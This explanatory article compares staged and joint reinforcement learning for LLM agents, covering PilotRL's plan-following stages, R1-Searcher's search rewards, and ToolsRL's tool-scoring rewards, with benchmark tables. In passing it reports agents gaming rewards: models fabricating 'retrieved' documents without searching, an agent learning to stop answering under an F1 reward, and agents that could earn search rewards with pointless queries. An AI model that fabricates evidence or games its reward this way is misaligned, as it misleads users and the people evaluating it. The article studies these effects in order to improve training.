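The researchers tested the models on held-out tasks from those four environments and on two environments not used in training, BabyAI and a text maze. They report marks out of 100 given by DeepSeek-V3, rather than success rates. The judge's instructions reserve 90 to 100 for direct, efficient success and 70 to 89 for success with detours. An attempt that completes most subtasks but misses the goal can get 50 to 69, and one that makes no meaningful progress gets less than 50. An average near 70 could therefore mean that the agent completes nearly everything clumsily, or that it does some tasks perfectly and fails many others. The ALFWorld marks are also not comparable with the success rates reported for other systems on ALFWorld.

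The table below shows each model's average across the six environments. Every two-stage run trained for two epochs per stage, so all the reinforcement-learning runs with plans trained for four epochs in total.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning, no plans | 63.59 | 63.33 | 67.00 | 64.64 |
| All rewards at once (joint) | 65.80 | 67.21 | 68.79 | 67.27 |
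| Stages 2 and 3 only | 64.98 | 66.63 | 68.36 | 66.66 |
| Stages 1 and 3 only | 65.62 | 66.19 | 67.89 | 66.57 |
| Stages 1 and 2 only | 66.04 | 67.94 | 69.44 | 67.81 |
| Stages 1 and 2 swapped | 67.22 | 69.36 | 68.87 | 68.48 |
| Full sequence, 1, 2, 3 | 68.53 | 70.43 | 69.77 | 69.58 |

The full sequence did best for every model. It beat joint training by an average of 2.31 points, which the paper reports as a 3.32% relative drop for joint training. The lead was 2.73 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.22 for Llama and 0.98 for Qwen3-8B. For comparison, GPT-4o averaged 67.98 without plans and without training on these tasks, but it is much older than today's best models.

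### What planning adds without stages

Plain reinforcement learning is the wrong baseline for judging the order of training, because it leaves out planning. That baseline used only the format and end-to-end rewards, in the ReAct style, and PilotRL beat it by 4.94 points on average. Joint training, which has the plans and all the rewards but no stages, beat the same baseline by 2.63 points. So slightly more than half of PilotRL's advantage over plain reinforcement learning appears without staging.

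| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training over plain reinforcement learning | +2.21 | +3.88 | +1.79 | +2.63 |
| Full sequence over joint training | +2.73 | +3.22 | +0.98 | +2.31 |

The first row combines the effect of having a plan with the effect of extra rewards for adherence and plan quality, and the experiments don't separate the two. But plans clearly helped these models even before training. When only the prompt differed, AdaPlan averaged 49.66 and ReAct 44.04.

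Plans can be harder for a weaker model to use. *HiPER* (2026) reports experiments on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three random seeds. Asking the untrained model to plan and then execute cut its success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%, possibly because it followed instructions poorly. But after training, planning helped. With only the prompt changed and the same single-stage training, it raised final success by 13.1 points for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and by 4.4 points for the Group-in-Group algorithm. The agent evidently learned to use its plans without a separate stage for following them.

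By contrast, *Learning When to Plan* (2025) supports some kind of preparatory stage for a model that can't yet plan well. Its agents played Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, and learned to decide when to write a plan. When reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, the agent that planned did worse than the one that did not. Planning became useful only after supervised fine-tuning on examples with plans. However, this preparation was imitation, and it taught the model both to write plans and to carry them out.

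Of the three models, Qwen3-8B gained the least from AdaPlan's prompt, joint training and staging. A model that already reasons over several steps may have less to gain from this kind of scaffold. With only three models, that is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2.31-point average gain would carry over to much larger systems.

### How much the order matters

Swapping the first two stages lowered the average by 1.10 points, from 69.58 to 68.48. The swapped sequence spent two epochs teaching the agent to write plans before the adherence stage. It still beat joint training by 1.21 points, so it kept about half of the benefit of staging. Lu and colleagues read the result as support for teaching guidance-following first. The result favours their order by a small margin, and both sequences ended with the same outcome-focused stage.

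The runs with a stage missing are harder to interpret. Removing Stage 1 lowered the score by 2.92 points, removing Stage 2 by 3.01 and removing Stage 3 by 1.77. Each run spent more time on the remaining stages, which makes it a better comparison than training for fewer epochs. But removing Stage 1 takes away both the adherence reward and DeepSeek-V3's plans. The drop shows that something in Stage 1 was useful, but not which part or whether it had to come first.

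Two of the three shortened sequences also did slightly worse than joint training, so dividing training into stages was not enough by itself to beat one combined stage. The sequence also had to include a reward for each skill the agent needed.

Other developers have tried both orders. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses PilotRL's order. It uses GRPO to train an executor to understand and follow a planner's plans, then trains the planner with the improved executor. As in PilotRL, the executor's first-stage reward depends partly on whether the final answer is right. *WebAnchor* (2026), a system for long web searches, optimises the plan first. Its second stage trains the executor with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 otherwise. That reward doesn't measure whether the executor followed the plan, so the method relies on good plans helping the executor reach the right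 answer.

*Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) reports a larger benefit from staging. Its system has a planner and an answerer, each with its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model. Training the two in separate stages beat training them together by 3.7 to 4.7 points across benchmarks, and a further test traced the gain to better plans. But the two versions also used different rewards. The staged version gave each part its own reward, while the joint version gave both a single reward based on the final answer, so a good plan earned no credit if the answerer then made a mistake. The gain may come more from clearer credit than from timing. PilotRL's joint run is a better control here because it kept the separate reward for plan quality.

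### What else changed in the joint run

Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker result from joint training to conflicts between rewards. They argue that the model can't reliably follow a plan early in training, so rewards for planning and execution push it in different directions and make the updates unstable. The obey-and-fail example shows how such a conflict could arise. The joint run also differed from the staged one in other ways, and those differences could also explain the gap.

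The most important difference is that the agent wrote its own plans throughout the joint run, but followed plans from DeepSeek-V3 for the first epoch of the staged run. Better plans should lead to more early successes, and so to more groups in which GRPO has both a success and a failure to compare. A joint run that used DeepSeek-V3's plans for its first epoch might have benefited in the same way. It would also have had fewer bad plans, where following the plan conflicts with completing the task.

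Borrowed plans can't be the whole explanation. The agent trained on Stages 1 and 3 followed them for two epochs, twice as long as in the full sequence, and had the lowest average of any run with plans. But that agent was never rewarded for writing good plans and had to use its own in testing, so this isn't a clean test either. Only joint training, at 67.27, and the sequence of Stages 2 and 3, at 66.66, used the agent's own plans from beginning to end. Staging shows no advantage in that comparison, although the staged run lacked the adherence reward that the joint run had.

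The final reward also differed. The staged agent spent its last epoch on format and outcome alone, which is close to what the test measures. The joint agent was still rewarded for adherence and plan quality when training ended, and these rewards could offset a failure. If the advantage comes from dropping the extra rewards at the end, an agent trained on all the rewards for three epochs and then on the outcome for one might do just as well, without learning to follow plans before writing them. Two further runs would help a great deal, one with that schedule and one with the full sequence but the agent's own plans in Stage 1.

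The claim that one model should both plan and execute has a similar problem with its control. Separate planner and executor models, each trained for two epochs, averaged 65.66, 3.92 points below PilotRL, but they skipped Stage 3. They scored 2.15 points below a single model that also skipped Stage 3 and trained for two epochs on each of the other stages. Sharing one model still seems to help, but a good part of the published difference comes from Stage 3.

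### How far to trust a two-point difference

Lu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, random seeds or error bars. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when only the seed changes, so it is hard to know how much of a one- or two-point difference is due to chance.

The detailed scores are somewhat reassuring. The full sequence beat joint training in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, which is unlikely to result from noise in scoring individual attempts. But each method's six scores for a model come from a single training run, so a lucky run would raise several of them together. The comparison therefore consists of three pairs of runs, and the staged run did better in all three.

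The evidence for the order effect is weaker. Qwen3-8B scored 69.06 on IQA after the full sequence and 73.86 after the swapped one. On Wordle, the same two runs scored 83.65 and 78.02. These differences are in opposite directions, and each is about five times as large as the average effect of the swap. On IQA, Qwen3-8B also scored higher after plain reinforcement learning (70.29) than after the full PilotRL sequence. The benefit of plans seems fairly well supported, the benefit of staging over joint training seems plausible for two of the models, and the 1.10-point benefit of this particular order seems very tentative.

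Nearly every part of the experiment relied on DeepSeek-V3. It wrote the Stage 1 plans, judged the rewards, marked the final results and simulated the environments. For the simulation, it received the agent's actions and a reference run in which an agent had completed the task, and wrote the environment's observations. It also decided whether the agent had reached the goal.

Lu and colleagues simulate the environments with DeepSeek-V3 for two reasons. They consider it reliable because it can infer the agent's situation and goal from the dialogue, whereas the original simulators return only low-level feedback such as the positions of objects. It also costs less to run than household simulators that have to load and render three-dimensional scenes. The cost argument is less convincing for ALFWorld, which has a text version, and for Wordle, whose rules take a few lines of code. *EnvSimBench*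 (2026) notes that researchers have seldom checked whether language models simulate environments accurately enough for training, and that the models make characteristic errors because generating plausible text is different from applying fixed rules. For example, a model might put an egg in a simulated fridge because an egg is likely to be there. The reference run should prevent some of these errors, but it helps little when the agent goes somewhere the reference run did not. The simulation may also favour Stage 1, because plans written by DeepSeek-V3 could work unusually well in an environment that DeepSeek-V3 also simulates.

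The evidence for the judging is stronger than the evidence for the simulation. People agreed with the judge on 529 of 540 sampled results, or 98%. Agreement was lowest on TextCraft, at 93%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the task being creative and subjective, but that doesn't seem to fit a task that involves crafting a specified item from given recipes. High agreement on whether a judgement is correct also doesn't show that the judge can distinguish a score of 67 from a score of 69.

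The researchers repeated the main comparison for Qwen2.5-7B with two other models doing the marking instead of DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, PilotRL scored 69.55 and plain reinforcement learning 64.65. With Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 65.53 and 60.58. The lead stayed between 4.9 and 5.0 points whichever model they used, so it probably isn't due to a peculiarity of DeepSeek-V3's marking. They checked only the full system against the baselines this way, so the comparison of staged with joint training still relies on DeepSeek-V3 alone.

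### Whether adherence lasted

After Stage 1, the researchers kept scoring adherence but no longer used the score to update the model. Comparing scores before and after the later stages can therefore show whether the model forgot how to follow a plan. They show the curves for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its adherence rose sharply in Stage 1, then stayed stable with slight growth through Stages 2 and 3. Plan quality, which was also unrewarded in Stage 3, dipped at the start of that stage and then rose again. Lu and colleagues suggest that the planner was adapting to what the executor could do. The end-to-end score rose throughout.

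The curves show no sign of forgetting, but the conditions made it easier for the agent to keep following its plans. In Stage 2, the executability mark still gave some reward for agreement between plan and action. Only Stage 3 removed that reward completely, and it lasted for one pass through 5,725 tasks, or about 22 batches if each batch held 256 tasks. The outcome reward could also have maintained adherence indirectly, because after two epochs of practice at planning, the agent's plans were presumably good enough that following them was often the easiest way to finish the task. An agent with worse plans would have had more to gain from ignoring them.

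The adherence score also changed meaning after Stage 1, measuring whether the agent followed its own plan instead of DeepSeek-V3's. A model that has just written "go to the microwave" is likely to go there when it chooses its next action from the same history. If it does something else, it can revise the plan on the next turn to match. Adherence might therefore have stayed stable partly because the planner learned to predict what the executor would do, and not only because the executor kept following plans.

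The trained agent depended heavily on those revisions. In BabyAI, the Llama model scored 68.24 when it revised the plan after every action, 62.57 after every second action and 53.28 after every fifth. The average attempt grew from 15.8 steps to 24.5. An old plan was apparently worse than none, since the lowest of these scores is below the 59.74 that the same base model reached after plain reinforcement learning without a plan.

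A stronger test of whether guidance-following lasts would give the finished agent plans from another source and compare how closely it follows them with how closely it followed plans at the end of Stage 1. Testing an agent that skipped Stage 1 would also show how much plan-following comes from planning practice alone. *Learning When to Plan* comes closer to the first comparison. After supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, its agents could still follow plans written by people, and these plans helped them complete tasks in Crafter that they could not complete on their own.

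## R1-Searcher: rewarding the search before the answer

PilotRL uses a large language model to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Search agents allow a much simpler first reward, because a program can check whether the agent used its search engine. These agents answer questions by writing queries, reading the passages returned, and searching again if necessary. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) first rewarded the agent for searching at all, even if its answer was wrong, and only later for answering correctly.

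### When a model never tries its tool

The household tasks were hard to learn because successes were rare. A search agent can fail to learn to search because it already knows some of the answers. Suppose it attempts a question 16 times without searching and recalls the right answer in five attempts. GRPO can compare the successes with the failures, but the update only makes the successful recollections more likely. It can't favour searching, because none of the attempts includes a search.

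Agents can earn a surprising amount of reward by answering from memory. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from the search engine's copy of Wikipedia. An agent trained only on outcomes still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 866 of them, its attempts included both right and wrong answers, so on almost a tenth of the training set, the agent was probably rewarded more for good guesses than for good searches.

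Some models are much less likely than others to try the tool. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models under the same conditions. The general-purpose model soon learned to search, but the one specialised for reasoning struggled to start. With GRPO, the reasoning model averaged 10% on the test questions, compared with 42% for the general-purpose model. The researchers attribute this to its weaker instruction-following, which made it slow to learn the format of a search call.

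### Half a point for searching

In Stage 1 of R1-Searcher, the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the correct format, whether or not its answer is right. The format rules require it to put its reasoning, queries and final answer between the right tags. They also forbid it to write "retrieved" documents without making a query, which the model had sometimes done in earlier runs.

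One search earns as much as eight, the maximum allowed, and the reward ignores whether the query makes sense. Stage 1 therefore teaches the agent to call the search engine, but not to search well. (Other systems also supervise how well the agent uses a tool.)

Stage 2 removes the reward for searching. Correct format now earns 0 and incorrect format costs 2 points. The agent also gets an answer reward, the F1 score, which measures how many words its answer shares with the reference answer:

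$$R_{\text{answer}} = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

Here $PN$ is the number of words in the agent's answer, $RN$ is the number in the reference answer, and $IN$ is the number the two answers share. One test question is when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The reference answer is "20 June 1837", so $RN$ is 3.

| Agent's answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) | 1 |
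| June 1837 | 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) | 0.8 |
| He died on 20 June 1837 | 2 × 3 / (6 + 3) | 0.67 |
| 26 June 1830 | 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) | 0.33 |
| 29 January 1820 | 2 × 0 / (3 + 3) | 0 |

F1 gives partial credit for incomplete answers, but also for a wrong date in the right month. The format penalty outweighs the F1 reward, so a perfect answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The last answer in the table came from a model that Song and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning. It incorrectly identified George III from memory as the last Hanoverian king, then searched for the date of his death. That search would have earned the 0.5 reward in Stage 1, even though it was about the wrong king. The agent trained by reinforcement learning searched for the last king, found William IV, and then looked up when he died.

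Song and colleagues also tried a reward based on exact matches, which gave 1 for an answer identical to the reference and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the Qwen model averaged 39.7% across three benchmarks, compared with 60.6% with F1. In a different set-up, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that exact match did better, at 42.2% compared with 39.1% for F1. Their F1 agent had learned to stop answering, because no answer and a wrong answer both scored zero. R1-Searcher's format rules deduct 2 points for a missing answer, which may explain why F1 worked better there.

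### Choosing questions by difficulty

The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require combining several facts. Song and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how many attempts a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a search engine needed to answer correctly. They called a question medium if it took 10 to 20 attempts and difficult if it took more. Stage 1 used 350 medium questions. Stage 2 used 8,148 questions, 3,648 medium and 4,500 difficult.

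R1-Searcher trains Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Reinforce++, an algorithm related to GRPO. Musique and Bamboogle, two further sets of multi-step questions, tested whether the skill carried over to unfamiliar data. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. ReARTeR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, explores many possible search paths for each question.

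| System | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, Qwen | 75.0 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 31.4 |
| R1-Searcher, Llama | 74.6 | 62.8 | 54.4 | 28.2 |
| ReARTeR, GPT-4o-mini | 50.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| ReARTeR, Llama | 43.4 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 25.2 |

The paper's headline 48.2% improvement on HotpotQA is the trained Qwen model's relative gain over ReARTeR running on GPT-4o-mini. Its lead nearly disappeared on the two unfamiliar benchmarks. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also provide little evidence about the effect of training in stages, because none of the competing systems used the same training in a single stage.

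The only ablation of Stage 1 is a one-sentence observation that, without it, the Llama model answered every question directly instead of searching. Song and colleagues give no scores for this run and don't report the same test for Qwen. The result suggests that the Llama model needed some push to begin searching, but rewarding searches at the same time as answers might have worked just as well.

### After the search reward disappears

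Song and colleagues plot the number of searches during training but give no figures for before and after the reward switch. But the finished agent clearly still searched. When they replaced the Qwen agent's local copy of Wikipedia with Google, its score on Bamboogle improved by 18.2%, which wouldn't have happened if it had been answering from memory.

The choice of Stage 2 questions probably helped to preserve the habit of searching. A similar model had needed at least ten attempts at every one of them even with a search engine, so an agent would seldom have earned much reward by answering from memory alone. Agents trained with the difficult questions also searched more than agents trained without them.

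A few months later, the same team tried to reduce searching. In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained on outcomes rely too much on search engines and neglect what they already know. Their new reward gives the correct attempt with the fewest searches a bonus, which is larger when the number of searches varies more between attempts. The resulting agent made 42.9% fewer searches than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

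An outcome reward doesn't always preserve searching, however. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a run in which a searching agent was rewarded only for its final answer. At step 300, 0.5% of attempts skipped searching. By step 400 all of them did, and accuracy had fallen from 26.0% to 21.8%. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that produced a final answer rose from about half to 99%, so the agent may have stopped searching partly because this made it easier to finish. The experiment shows that an agent can lose a search habit it has already acquired, even though searching would improve its answers, but it doesn't isolate which training choice caused the collapse.

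### Lucy pays for good searching only after a right answer

Lucy, a 1.7-billion-parameter web-search agent, uses almost the opposite rule. In its first stage, Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Lucy*, calculated the reward as

$$R_1 = r_{\text{correct}} \times \log(1.001 + r_{\text{correct}} \times b),$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The behaviour score $b$ combines rewards for successful tool calls, correct format, valid tags, concise reasoning and reading pages instead of only searching for them. If the answer is wrong, the whole reward is zero, however well the agent used its tools.

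The reading component has a weight of 3.0, while no other weight exceeds 0.2. It depends on the ratio of pages visited to searches made. Two visits per search give a score of 0.71 before weighting, and five give 1. If the agent makes more searches than visits, the score is −0.5, which can push the reward for a right answer below zero, so the agent would have scored higher with a wrong answer. Stage 2 drops the reading component and gives 1 point only if the answer, tags and format are all correct.

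*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used no tool reward. It trained its agent in a single stage, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The next table compares the three rewards, assuming that every attempt has the right format. Lucy's figures also assume that an agent that searches does so once and reads two pages, and that one that never searches gets no reading reward. They leave out the very small reward for concise reasoning.

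| Attempt | R1-Searcher, Stage 1 | Lucy, Stage 1 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, right answer | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Searches, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never searches, right answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Never searches, wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three, only R1-Searcher rewards searching when every answer is wrong. This ensures the agent learns to use its tool, but the agent could earn the full reward with a pointless query, so the stage has to be short. Lucy prevents searching for its own sake by giving no reward for a search that doesn't lead to a right answer. It also gives less for a right answer from memory than for one found by searching and reading. But Lucy's rule can only teach the model to search if the untrained model sometimes searches and answers correctly, so it would not have helped a model that never searched.

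Lucy scored 78.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with web tools. A related 4-billion-parameter agent scored 80.7%. Dao and colleagues don't compare their reward with a simpler one, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

### Can the answer reward teach searching by itself?

Search-R1 shows that some models don't need a separate search stage. The prompt included instructions for searching, and the 7-billion-parameter base model searched more often as training went on. It averaged 43.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 30.4% for a system that always searched once and 27.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine.

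Rewarding useful searches in the same stage as correct answers didn't reliably help. In their empirical study, Jin and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward of 0.1 when its final answer was wrong but the passages it had found contained the correct one. With GRPO, the average score rose from 38.2% to 38.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and fell from 42.0% to 41.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With PPO, both models did worse. The researchers suggest that the answer reward already favours useful queries, since finding the right passage usually helps the agent answer.

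*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of whether the search reward should come first. Its system, DeSA, begins with a recall reward, which is 1 if any retrieved passage contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is harder to earn than the one in R1-Searcher's Stage 1, because a search about the wrong king would normally earn nothing. Stage 2 rewards only an exact match with the correct answer. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both rewards at once, weighted equally.

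| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answer reward only (Search-R1) | 33.6% |
| Both rewards at once | 35.0% |
| Recall first, then answers (DeSA) | 36.3% |

Without stages, DeSA therefore keeps about half of its lead over Search-R1, much as PilotRL did with its own lead. The remaining 1.3 points are modest, and more than three-quarters of them come from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Joint training did better only on Natural Questions. The benefit of stages also depended on the first-stage reward. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for repeated or invalid searches to Stage 1, the average fell to 34.7%, slightly below joint training.

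DeSA reports search figures from before and after Stage 2, which R1-Searcher does not. The agent's recall, the share of attempts in which it found the correct answer, rose from 62.6% at the end of Stage 1 to 64.5% at the end of Stage 2. The share of attempts that skipped searching, repeated a query or made an invalid one fell from 14.6% to 7.0%. The agent therefore kept its search skill, and even improved slightly, after the reward for searching was removed. An agent trained only on answers had 59.5% recall and made these errors in 23.4% of attempts.

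After about 50 steps of Stage 1, however, the agent's answers suddenly got worse while its recall kept rising. Starting Stage 2 after this collapse made training less stable, and the agent took much longer to recover its ability to answer. Wang and colleagues recommend switching to Stage 2 just before answer accuracy begins to fall.

More detailed rewards for searching don't always produce better answers. Zhao and colleagues compared Search-R1's simple answer reward with three methods that assign credit to individual steps, using the same data and software for all four. The answer reward had the highest average score in three of five combinations of model and tool format. Adding the missing Wikipedia documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. The study weakens the case for elaborate search rewards, but it didn't test whether such rewards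 should come first, because all four methods used a single training stage.

Training with the answer reward did not make the agent search more thoroughly in that study. The agent found 37.2% of the supporting documents after training, down from 41.7% before. Training with the Group-in-Group algorithm raised that share from 40.0% to 49.6%, yet the two trained agents answered almost equally well, at 64.0% and 63.5%. Evidently, an agent can answer many of these questions without finding all the supporting documents.

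### What replaced the search stage

Many later search agents still begin with a preparatory stage, but it usually consists of worked examples. R1-Searcher++ replaced its predecessor's search-reward stage with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts. *R²-Searcher* (2026) also uses supervised fine-tuning, to teach the agent to write useful queries before reinforcement learning. Its agent had a higher search success rate than a rival from the start of reinforcement learning, and still led at step 180, by about 75% to 70%.

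Worked examples can also teach an agent to search too much. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with a 14-billion-parameter model that typically made about three tool calls per question. After supervised fine-tuning, the most common number was ten, and after reinforcement learning, most attempts used between five and eight. For a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning tripled the number of calls on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy from 52% to 46%.

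Another option is to keep a small incentive to search throughout training. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. When every answer is wrong, an attempt that searched scores higher than one that didn't, as in R1-Searcher's first stage. But a right answer from memory still scores 0.9, so the agent has little reason to search when it knows the answer. Together, the two penalties raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter model from 39.1% to 42.9%. They mainly corrected the model's failure to answer, so the search penalty may have contributed little to that gain.

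## ToolsRL: mastering the tools before answering with them

R1-Searcher's first stage rewards an agent for searching, even if the query is pointless. When the tools act on images, a program can often check whether the agent made the right call. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) used such checks in ToolsRL, a two-stage method from Amazon and Northeastern University, described in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The agent can rotate or flip an image, zoom in on part of it, or draw lines and points on it. Each call produces a new image, and the agent has up to ten turns to make calls before it answers.

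Stage 1 gives no credit for answering the underlying question, whereas PilotRL rewarded task completion from the start. One Stage 1 item quotes a question about a label on yellow fabric on a cabinet shelf. The agent has to zoom in on the objects mentioned and report which zoom showed each one, but doesn't have to say what the label reads. In Stage 2, the agent gets ordinary questions with all the tools available and earns a reward only for the right answer and the correct format.

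### Scoring a tool call

The researchers knew the correct tool calls for every Stage 1 item. For zooming, they used datasets that mark where objects are. They rotated or flipped the documents themselves, and they generated the charts with code, so they knew the position of every point.

To score a zoom, Dong and colleagues compare the agent's crop with a box around the target. They use a version of the F1 score that counts pixels and puts more weight on recall:

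$$\text{zoom score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of target pixels inside the crop, $FN$ is the number of target pixels outside it, and $FP$ is the number of background pixels inside it. Ordinary F1 would give $FP$ a weight of 1. Suppose the target is a label 100 pixels square. Under ordinary F1, a 300-pixel square crop around the label scores 0.20, while a tight crop that cuts the label in half scores 0.67. With the lower weight on background, the larger crop scores 0.71 and the half-label crop still scores 0.67. This ranking makes sense because an agent can read a label with some shelf around it but not half a label. The lower weight raised accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of finding small details, from 42.9% to 46.3%.

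For rotating and flipping, the score is 1 if the image is upright and 0 otherwise.

The score for drawing falls with distance from the correct position. On a chart 768 pixels wide, a vertical line scores zero if it is 192 pixels off, a quarter of the width, and 0.75 if it is 48 pixels off. If a task needs several lines or points, missing or extra ones lower the score. Dong and colleagues also tried giving credit only within 10 pixels. The agent then marked points 0.23 times per question, compared with 0.64 times with the graded score. Near misses scored zero under the strict rule, so GRPO had few score differences to compare, as in the all-failure groups of the egg task.

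An attempt can contain several calls, so the Stage 1 reward averages two scores:

$$R_1 = \frac{\text{score of the best call} + \text{score of the call the answer cites}}{2} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Suppose three calls score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. An agent that cites the second call gets 0.9 before the format reward, and one that cites the third gets 0.65. The first term encourages exploration, because a bad call never reduces the best score. The second term requires the agent to recognise which call worked.

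### Rotated documents, and everything else

The main test is DocVQA-RF, a set of questions about documents in which the researchers rotated or flipped 70% of the images. It gives partial credit for answers that nearly match the reference text. V-Star and HR-Bench test perception in high-resolution images, and each has two sets of questions, S and C. The researchers compared ToolsRL with three single-stage alternatives: the answer reward alone, the answer reward plus a bonus for calling a tool, and the answer reward plus the Stage 1 tool rewards. All of them also used a format reward.

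| Benchmark | Base model | Answer reward only | Answer reward and call bonus | Tool and answer rewards together | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated documents (DocVQA-RF) | 50.2 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Rotated infographics (InfoVQA-RF) | 53.8 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| Shrunken infographics (InfoVQA-Res) | 50.9 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 71.0 |
| V-Star, S | 78.2 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.6 |
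| V-Star, C | 73.6 | 89.5 | 80.3 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K, S | 83.8 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K, C | 56.9 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 53.4 | 60.6 |
| VisualProbe | 28.4 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 46.5 |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 41.2 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| Charts (ChartQA-Pro) | 31.7 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 38.8 |
| Tables (TableVQA) | 66.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Simple average | 55.9 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 67.8 |

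Staging beat joint training by 19.2 points on rotated documents and by 5.5 points on average, a larger average lead than in PilotRL or DeSA. Combining the tool and answer rewards in one stage produced a worse agent than the answer reward alone, with lower scores on nine of the eleven benchmarks and a tie on another. In PilotRL and DeSA, by contrast, joint training improved on the outcome reward alone.

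The gains from staging are uneven. Rotated documents and shrunken infographics account for two-thirds of staging's total lead over training with the answer reward alone. On the other nine benchmarks, the lead averages 1.4 points. On TableVQA, all three methods scored within half a point of each other (70.6, 70.5 and 70.2), and on the C questions of V-Star they were even closer.

Dong and colleagues also compare ToolsRL with other published systems, such as DeepEyes, which scored 61.3 on rotated documents. But DeepEyes could only zoom, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

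### When the first stage helps

A likely explanation is that the first stage helps when the agent needs a tool that it wouldn't learn to use well from the answer reward alone. A tool adds little when the model can already read an upright table, but an upside-down document is much harder to read. In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen2.5-VL family scored 85.0 on a text-reading benchmark with normal images, 45.6 with the images turned upside down, and 8.7 with them flipped vertically.

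Zooming seems less essential. Guo and colleagues note that it often adds only 2% to 5% to accuracy, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match the result. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly on V-Star, HR-Bench and VisualProbe. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Dong and colleagues, using an answer reward and a zoom tool, and tested it throughout training with and without the tool. Changes in the tool's effect accounted for only about 30% of the total change they measured. The rest also appeared without the tool, so the model had mostly become better at looking at the original image. This would explain why ToolsRL's first stage added little on V-Star, where the answer reward alone already brought the S score to 93.0.

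The rotated infographics don't fit this explanation well. They were rotated and flipped in the same way as the documents, yet staging scored only 1.4 points more on them than the answer reward alone. The training data included 3,000 rotated documents but no infographics, so the agent may have learned a skill that works best on ordinary pages. Or infographics may be hard even when upright. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the agent corrected the orientation on each benchmark, which would help distinguish these two possibilities.

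The result on the shrunken infographics is easier to explain. The staged agent scored 10.8 points higher than one trained with the answer reward alone. The researchers had reduced large images to at most 512 pixels on each side. Zooming can't recover the lost detail, but it enlarges the small text that remains.

### Falling back on text

Dong and colleagues report that under joint training, models often reasoned only in text and answered from the original image instead of using tools. They argue that the two kinds of reward conflict, and that an agent rewarded for correct answers during this training has no chance to learn how a tool can help.

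When Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) started reinforcement learning from models such as Qwen2.5-VL in *CodeV*, attempts that used code to manipulate the image were correct less often than direct answers, and the models soon stopped using the code. Suppose that in a GRPO group, eight attempts use a tool and three are right, while eight answer directly and five are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the tool-using attempts average −0.25 and the direct ones +0.25. The update therefore favours direct answers, even if the tool would be more useful once the agent had practised with it.

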